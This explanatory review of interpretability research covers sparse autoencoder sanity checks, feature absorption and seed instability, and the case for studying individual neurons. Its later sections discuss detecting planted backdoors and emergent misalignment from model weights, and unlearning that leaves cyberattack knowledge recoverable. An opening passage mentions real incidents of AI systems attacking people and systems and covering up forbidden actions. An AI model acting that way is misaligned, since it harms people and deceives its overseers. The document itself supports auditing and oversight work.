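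Lindsey also points to real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on people and computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating them often means finding out what a model was representing when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. The harm-framing study addressed the same kind of question for a much simpler behaviour. Such an investigation has to explain one event, which researchers may be able to do without decomposing the whole network.

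The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but now also studies them at other levels of abstraction. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, and the lens averages many of these to get one linear map for each layer. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, which groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably than the original lens. On the question about Dallas, such a lens might show "Texas" at a middle layer, but researchers would need other evidence to establish how the model arrived at "Texas" and whether its answer depended on that concept.

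## Tests with known answers: do dictionaries recover a model's real features?

Anthropic's researchers could test their account of Haiku's wrong answers by changing features and checking the answers. They could not test whether the dictionary had divided the model's activity into the units the model uses, because nobody has a list of a real model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in two ways. It tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, and it compares dictionaries trained on real models with dictionaries that were prevented from learning properly. Most SAE designs did badly on the first test. The second mainly cast doubt on the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs.

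### Activations built from 3,200 known features

Each invented activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of a few directions from a collection of 3,200:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the randomly chosen direction of true feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 true features were present at a time. The researchers trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features and set them to use about 20 at once, so the dictionaries had the right size and sparsity. Nobody knows the right values for a real model.

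The four designs tested were the top-k SAE, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the Matryoshka SAE. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each activation, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another, so the first few features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own.

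To measure recovery, the researchers found the dictionary feature closest in direction to each true feature. When all the true features were equally common, the top-k design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the frequent ones.

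A dictionary can miss so many features and still reconstruct well because some features occur far more often than others. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. A dictionary reduces its reconstruction error most by learning the common features, and it can approximate the rest with directions that match no single true feature. The top-k dictionary found about five times as many features as the others at the same explained variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect the difference.

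The test is harsh in that it puts 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions. Each direction then has a neighbour at a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which lowers that similarity to about 0.15. They also made some features occur together and arranged 10,880 of them in hierarchies, in which a narrow feature can be present only if a broader one is. They deliberately gave their dictionaries too few features, 4,096, because they expect dictionaries for real models to have too few as well.

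Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each dictionary feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best and calculated its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how often it is right when it fires) and sensitivity (how often it fires when the true feature is present). The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes did better, at 0.974, in line with what Kantamneni and colleagues had found on real models. Every concept in this test was a direction, so the SAEs' errors can't be put down to concepts not being directions, a common explanation for their poor results on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead blame the SAE designs and how they train.

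The two studies differ on which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for top-k. They used a different measure and settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test the plain top-k design. They also found that many Matryoshka features never fire when the dictionary can use only a few at a time.

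### Half-random dictionaries on real models

In the second test, Korznikov and colleagues checked whether the usual scores distinguish a properly trained dictionary from a handicapped one. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and handicapped some of them in one of three ways. They froze the feature directions at random values, let the directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, or froze the encoder weights, which determine when each feature fires.

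The evaluation used four scores. Explained variance measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations. For the interpretability score, one language model labels a feature and another uses the label to predict which texts activate it; guessing scores 0.5. Probing measures how well the best single feature detects a concept such as a profession or a language. The editing test checks whether researchers can, for example, change the features active on "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

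These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma, averaged over three runs:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary whose directions were kept near their starting values scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some of the first dictionary's features had convincing labels, such as words expressing kindness.

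The claim in the paper's abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. No baseline was close on every measure, and the closest probing and editing scores came from different baselines. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The editing results from the other two layers tested add little, because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

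The baselines could also learn more than their names suggest. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit still allows a great deal of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, but the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

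*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps to explain these results by auditing the same kinds of score. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its directions, so that each feature had the direction of another. The probing and interpretability scores did not change, because both depend only on when features fire, but the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A dictionary with frozen directions but a trained encoder can therefore do well on probing and interpretability even if its directions are meaningless.

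Chanin also tested a completely random SAE, which scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks in the audit. Its interpretability score was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE, and its editing score was 0.29. Training therefore adds something that these benchmarks can detect. But the random SAE still scored 0.74 on probing with five features, compared with 0.86 for the trained one. Someone who saw only the 0.74 might mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

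### Splitting and absorption

One recognisable pattern of failure is splitting, where a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. For example, a deception feature might become separate features for forged documents, lies to customers and bluffs in games. Splitting has been measured in Claude 3 Sonnet, where eleven features in the largest dictionary replaced one San Francisco feature. Each of the new features may be accurate, but a monitor that reads only one will miss what the others cover.

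Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a narrow one for forged invoices. Both should fire on a forged invoice, because every forged invoice is deceptive. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions of the two concepts, perpendicular and of length 1, so that the activation is $u_1 + u_2$. The dictionary can rebuild it with both features at strength 1. It can also tilt the narrow feature to $u_2 + \delta u_1$ and reduce the general feature's strength to $1 - \delta$ on these texts. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sparsity penalty is now proportional to

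$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls from 2 when $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 when $\delta = 1$, at which point the general feature does not activate on any forged invoice. It still activates on other kinds of deception, so its strongest examples look right and its label is convincing.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for features in such a hierarchy, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss while reconstruction stays perfect, provided that the narrow concept sometimes occurs. Training therefore encourages this fault. It does so in a top-*k* SAE for a similar reason, because absorption frees one of the *k* active latents to represent another feature.

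The proof does not show how often absorption happens. The nearest measurement comes from the benchmark where two thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies, on which the best F1 score was 0.88. If precision and sensitivity were equal, a typical feature would miss 12% of the cases it should detect. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, which is what absorption would produce. Both results could also have other causes.

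### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. Suppose two dictionaries trained with different seeds each have room for two features about fraud. One might split fraud into email fraud and telephone fraud, and the other into fraud against pensioners and fraud against companies. Both could reconstruct the activations about equally well, but a researcher would get a different list of concepts from each.

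In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across random seeds, which supports the advice of Barez and colleagues not to present SAE features as the model's true features.

Some features reappear across training runs much more consistently than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on the small model GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in almost every run and about 10% in almost none. With ten times as much training data, about 8% still reappeared in almost none.

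The unstable features were mostly minor. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels referred to word fragments more than three times as often. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

These are averages over ordinary text, however, so a concept that matters only in a rare dangerous situation would barely affect them. Barez and colleagues also report that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially. They recommend publishing a dictionary's stability along with its reconstruction loss. A feature is more credible if it also appears elsewhere. For example, Vetter and colleagues found a close counterpart in Gemma 3 to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

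### Patterns in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error can contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, so researchers cannot safely ignore it as they could random noise. Suppose a dictionary has features for invoices and for requests for payment, but none for forgery. The error on forged invoices will point in roughly the same direction each time, because it contains the missing concept. Later layers of the model can still use that information, although no feature represents it. Such losses probably help explain why the AUROC of Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful requests fell by 0.048 on new kinds of prompt when the probe was applied to reconstructions instead of the original activations.

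A dictionary can reduce its reconstruction error without finding the missing concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, a design that selects features one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error. It gave the best reconstructions on their benchmark but did poorly at recovering the true features. When they packed the true features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved further but its features matched the true ones less well, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

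### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may not fit the assumption that one direction represents one concept. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The position takes two numbers to specify, so no single direction can represent it. An SAE could cover the circle with several features, each responding to a range of positions, but the boundaries would be arbitrary and might change if the SAE were trained with another seed.

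Gerasimov and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem with 100 invented features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The dictionaries found the plane more reliably than the features within it. Each invented feature was still a direction, so the experiment shows what happens when many features share a plane, not how SAEs handle a circular concept.

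The unstable features in the GPT-2 dictionaries occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were largely the same from one run to the next. The dictionaries apparently all captured something in that region but divided it into features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. Where one does, an auditor might do better to monitor the whole group of features than to rely on a single one.

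### Interpretable features from networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so its features should be hard to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and was scored on how well it could identify from the labels where the features fired. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained ones.

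The features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. In a randomised network, they typically fired on one or a few words. One responded to "small" but received a label about adjectives describing size, which makes a detector for one word sound like a detector for a concept. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, but those in the randomised models did not become more complex with depth.

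The likely explanation is that language is already sparse, since each word appears in only a few places. A given word always enters the network as the same vector, and even random layers preserve much of that regularity. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the interpretability scores fell close to chance.

Other experiments did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in interpretability for one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap for small models than for large ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones, but they note that board games lack the sparse structure of language. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which examines single coordinates of activations instead of SAE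 features, found almost no coherent features in three untrained models.

Stability across seeds also separates trained models from randomised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2, few features reappeared from run to run, although their labels could still score highly. Heap and colleagues show that a high average interpretability score is not enough to establish that the features reflect something the model learned, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

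Random controls are useful for more than checking labels. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect that supervised fine-tuning had changed a model by more than the normal variation between runs. A dictionary of random directions, the only one tried, also detected the change, so the paper does not count the result as evidence about the trained features. Similarly, in model diffing, a change in a feature's activity may show that the model changed without showing that the labelled concept did. OpenAI's steering experiments on GPT-4o are better evidence because they tested what the features did.

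### What newer designs have improved

Newer designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity, but some are less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2. The table gives the share of features that reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and the share that reappeared in at most 5%.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Reappeared almost always | Reappeared almost never |
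|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design with ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

Hierarchical top-k trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Like JumpReLU, it recovers some of the stability that plain top-k loses, with only slightly worse reconstruction. The basic design is highly stable, but this doesn't prove that it is accurate, because several runs can learn the same wrong feature.

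Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. The method makes results easier to reproduce, but it favours common features, so it could leave out a rare harmful concept that only one run found.

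Matryoshka SAEs address the problem of hierarchies by making the first features in the dictionary represent broad concepts. They led on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which suggests that this helps. However, Korznikov and colleagues ranked them last on the same benchmark and found that they recovered less than 10% of the features in a test of their own. Top-k SAEs did well in that test, but their success may not carry over to real models. When Korznikov and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on Gemma, the handicapped versions came about as close to the fully trained one as they had with other designs.

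It is also hard to tell whether a new design is better. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On one benchmark, which tests whether removing features corrects a biased classifier, a perfect dictionary built from the true features of artificial data scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

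### Finding a harmful concept and ruling one out

An auditor looking for a harmful concept needs only one feature that leads to it. Splitting does little harm here, because any of the pieces will do. Absorption may also leave a usable clue. If the deception feature doesn't activate on a forged invoice, the feature for forged invoices still should, although an auditor who searches the labels only for "deception" will miss it. A greater danger is a misleading label, such as one that names a concept when the feature only detects a single word. Testing the feature on new examples and steering with it can reveal the mistake.

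Seed dependence is manageable for an auditor, who can train several dictionaries. If a feature has a 50% chance of appearing in each dictionary, at least one of five will contain it 97% of the time. If the chance is 5%, at least one of ten will contain it only about 40% of the time.

Ruling out a harmful concept is much harder, because any of several failures could hide it. The dictionary may lack a feature for the concept, the general feature may fail to activate in just the cases that matter, or the concept may lie in the reconstruction error or need several directions. Training with more seeds helps only if the runs miss different features. In the test with known features, the dictionaries systematically missed the rare ones, and other runs with the same design and loss would probably miss them too. Even the top-k dictionary, which had the right size and sparsity, missed 57% of the features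 when their frequencies varied.

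## Individual neurons as an alternative to learned features

Splitting, absorption and unstable features are problems with the learned dictionary. Neurons are part of the model itself, so studying them requires no trained dictionary and introduces no reconstruction error. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic made a new case for studying neurons, which most of the field had avoided for years.

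### Why researchers set neurons aside

The field began by studying individual neurons. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined neurons in the image network Inception v1 and found many of them understandable. They could see, for example, how the network combined wheels and windows to detect a car. They also found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed much harder to understand. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their small language model rated for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, roughly 5,200 of them, or about 1.7%, were interpretable.

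Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further objections. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Models also seemed to spread each fact over many neurons, so reading or editing one neuron would achieve little.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

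In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the original evidence. He had looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and noticed that they share a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds two more examples, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron.

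It is easy to find something in common between images after seeing them, so the pool table and the train are better evidence for the V shape, which predicts them when "cats and cars" does not. A revision to the essay on October 30 clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The new description gives a coherent account of what the neuron responds to, but an auditor who found the neuron active still could not tell which of these objects was in the picture.

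Cammarata also rejects the circuit that *Zoom In* gave as an example of superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons supposedly recovered it from them. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit like it.

Inception v1's last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts rather than unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together because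 they have too few neurons, since smaller networks would then be harder to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on related roles as it develops during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed two unrelated things. In another example from the essay, which thezvi quotes, a neuron in a frontier language model fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

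### Poles, jobs and thresholds

Cammarata's best-known estimate is for the language model Qwen3-32B, and it counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The simple ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, but most current language models use gated neurons, which can have both:

$$a_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $g_k$ and $u_k$ are two sets of weights belonging to neuron $k$, and $a_k$ is its activation. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron adds $a_k d_k$ to the residual stream, where $d_k$ is a fixed direction. If the gate's value is 3, the neuron adds $6\,d_k$ when the second factor is 2 and $-6\,d_k$ when it is −2, and these two outputs may have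 quite different meanings.

In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The 90% figure would be lower if it counted neurons instead, because both of a neuron's poles would need to have one main function. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of this, both would meet the criterion in only 81% of neurons.

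The figures also depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic, which also activates more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period. Suppose its activations reach 10 on the Titanic, 4 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. A researcher who ignores activations below half the maximum finds one subject, and a researcher who ignores only those below a tenth finds three. The second researcher must then judge whether the three count as one job. Cammarata says the score is only a rough guide, which he kept because early reviewers wanted a number.

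Neel Nanda disagrees with this judgement. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a good objection, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts. A stricter test would be whether someone who knew a neuron's main job could predict its offshoots.

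The 90% figure and the 1.7% from 2023, which news reports often compare, come from different models, tools and standards, and thezvi warns against treating the difference as a like-for-like improvement. A closer comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the increase. Better tools and a more generous definition could each explain it, and the 70% figure does not separate their effects.

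### A small circuit for choosing a verb

Neurons can also be tested without relying on anyone's labels. If a model's computation runs through individual neurons, a small set of them should be enough to produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has".

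They measured how far the score of the correct verb form exceeded that of the wrong one. They then kept a chosen set of neurons, the circuit, and replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the correct form's lead in the full model, $m(C)$ is its lead when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its lead when nothing does. If these are 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuit is complete, the lead should then disappear.

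About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, researchers had often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which sum the contributions of its neurons. These coordinates have no special meaning, for the same reason that the residual stream's don't. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second reason was the attribution method, and a better one closed the remaining gap. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between a singular and a plural sentence by the gradient of the verb's lead, computed on a simplified copy of the model.

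Verb agreement in four sentence patterns is a simple behaviour, and a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. But Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Without training a transcoder, they found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. However, their simplified copy of the model holds attention patterns fixed, so the method, like attribution graphs, cannot explain how those patterns form.

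### Predicting when a neuron fires

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, appeared on November 10. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

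To count a neuron's roles, they traced which earlier components drove it on each text and which later ones used its output, then grouped the texts by these connections. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with much larger effects than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is stricter than looking for a theme in the activating texts. Looking for a theme barely helped Claude distinguish similar-looking features, such as the two for green.

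AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's strength on each token where it was highly active. Using these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be repaired.
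- A language model wrote new texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text rarely resembles whatever activates a given neuron, whereas a monitor for deception would have to distinguish lies from jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. The second result is more informative because it compares the description with what the rest of the model gets from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

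### Reading what a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons, like those of SAE features, are based on the texts that activate them. Working together at Anthropic, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap instead described each neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. They could translate this contribution into words with the Jacobian lens because it always lies along a fixed direction, $d_k$.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on when it fires does not mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so its useful output is $-d_k$, and reading $d_k$ without checking the sign would give the wrong result.

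In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is a share of occasions, so it doesn't estimate how many neurons have only one meaning. The "John" neuron can be active in text about hacking or text about the Bible, but it contributes just one concept on each occasion. This is reassuring for steering but less so for monitoring, because the neuron's activity alone can't show which of the two topics the text is about.

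Shone and Dunlap also tested the other two objections. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so facts do seem to be distributed across neurons. But those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still interpret them.

### Neurons as detectors and steering directions

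*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a second post from the same day, tests whether neurons are useful for safety. The researchers used models with public weights. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons for each concept, based on the passages on which each neuron fires most strongly, an automated description of the neuron, and the words that the Jacobian lens reads from its output. This method required no trained dictionary or labelled examples.

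The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for texts with similar meaning, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also done worse than trained probes, so a probe is still the better choice for a known danger with plenty of examples. Neurons would be more useful for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet, or when harmful text avoids the obvious words.

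Shone and Dunlap also steered models with the neurons' output directions, which worked about as well as trained methods without requiring that training. Matching trained methods is a modest standard, though, because prompting had beaten SAE features, contrast directions and fine-tuning in AxBench. The result also fits Arad and colleagues' finding that good steering features are those that affect the output, since choosing neurons by their output directions selects for the same property.

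### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Neurons have a practical advantage in model diffing. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but leaves its neurons in place, so researchers can directly compare neuron 2,760 of layer 28 in the original and fine-tuned models. OpenAI needed a dictionary trained on the base model to find the toxic persona feature, and had to assume that the dictionary's features meant the same thing after fine-tuning. Comparing neurons requires no dictionary and can be done using only the weights, before anyone has guessed which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

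Shone and Dunlap applied this to three kinds of planted behaviour: emergent misalignment, backdoors (hidden triggers in a prompt that switch on a trained behaviour), and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no apparent connection with the trait. In each case, they looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour and used them to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

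Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, much as GPT-4o already had features for villains before it learned to give bad advice. Neuron descriptions written for the original model may therefore remain useful in the fine-tuned one. An auditor should still check them, because in the open replication of the auditing game, the SAE feature that fired on several biases had responded mainly to unrelated text in the original model. The behaviours Shone and Dunlap studied were also planted, so finding them is weak evidence that the method would find natural ones.

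### Knowledge that survived unlearning

Comparing neurons also revealed a weakness in unlearning, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes how Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with a cyberattack. Accuracy had fallen towards chance, as the developers of the unlearning methods intended.

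The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most questions the original model had answered correctly.

The unlearning methods with the best scores on the standard test worked like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity but stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted answer selection but left the knowledge intact. Restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered lost answers in some models, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Another family of methods, including gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the unwanted text), seemed to leave the answer computed in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. These methods also did more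 damage on unrelated text.

The comparison with random neurons makes this good causal evidence. The study did not test whether the 14 models could give practical help with an attack, and choosing the right answer from a short list is much easier than planning an attack.

### More neurons to read in larger models

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% suggests that a researcher could ignore most neurons, but it comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the study found how many neurons the model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase in Goodfire's experiment. These are the results for families of dense models, which have no experts or router:

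| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

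Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also looks less favourable when the count includes the tested model's one shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. On this count, inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm. It is unknown whether this applies to Goodfire's model, since its router depends less on which token it is handling.

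These numbers are consistent with the circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve one choice between two verb forms, whereas the 286,000 neurons have to preserve nearly everything that affects the model's predictions. A researcher with a specific question may need to read only a few hundred neurons, but ruling out every dangerous process in a large model would require checking far more on each token, and the number grows with the model.

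### Readable neurons and unreadable computation

Even if every neuron had a clear description, their combined effect might not. Nanda gives a deliberately absurd example in Hindustan Times, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, though neither description would alarm anyone. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests a milder version of the problem, since a single fact depended on many neurons.

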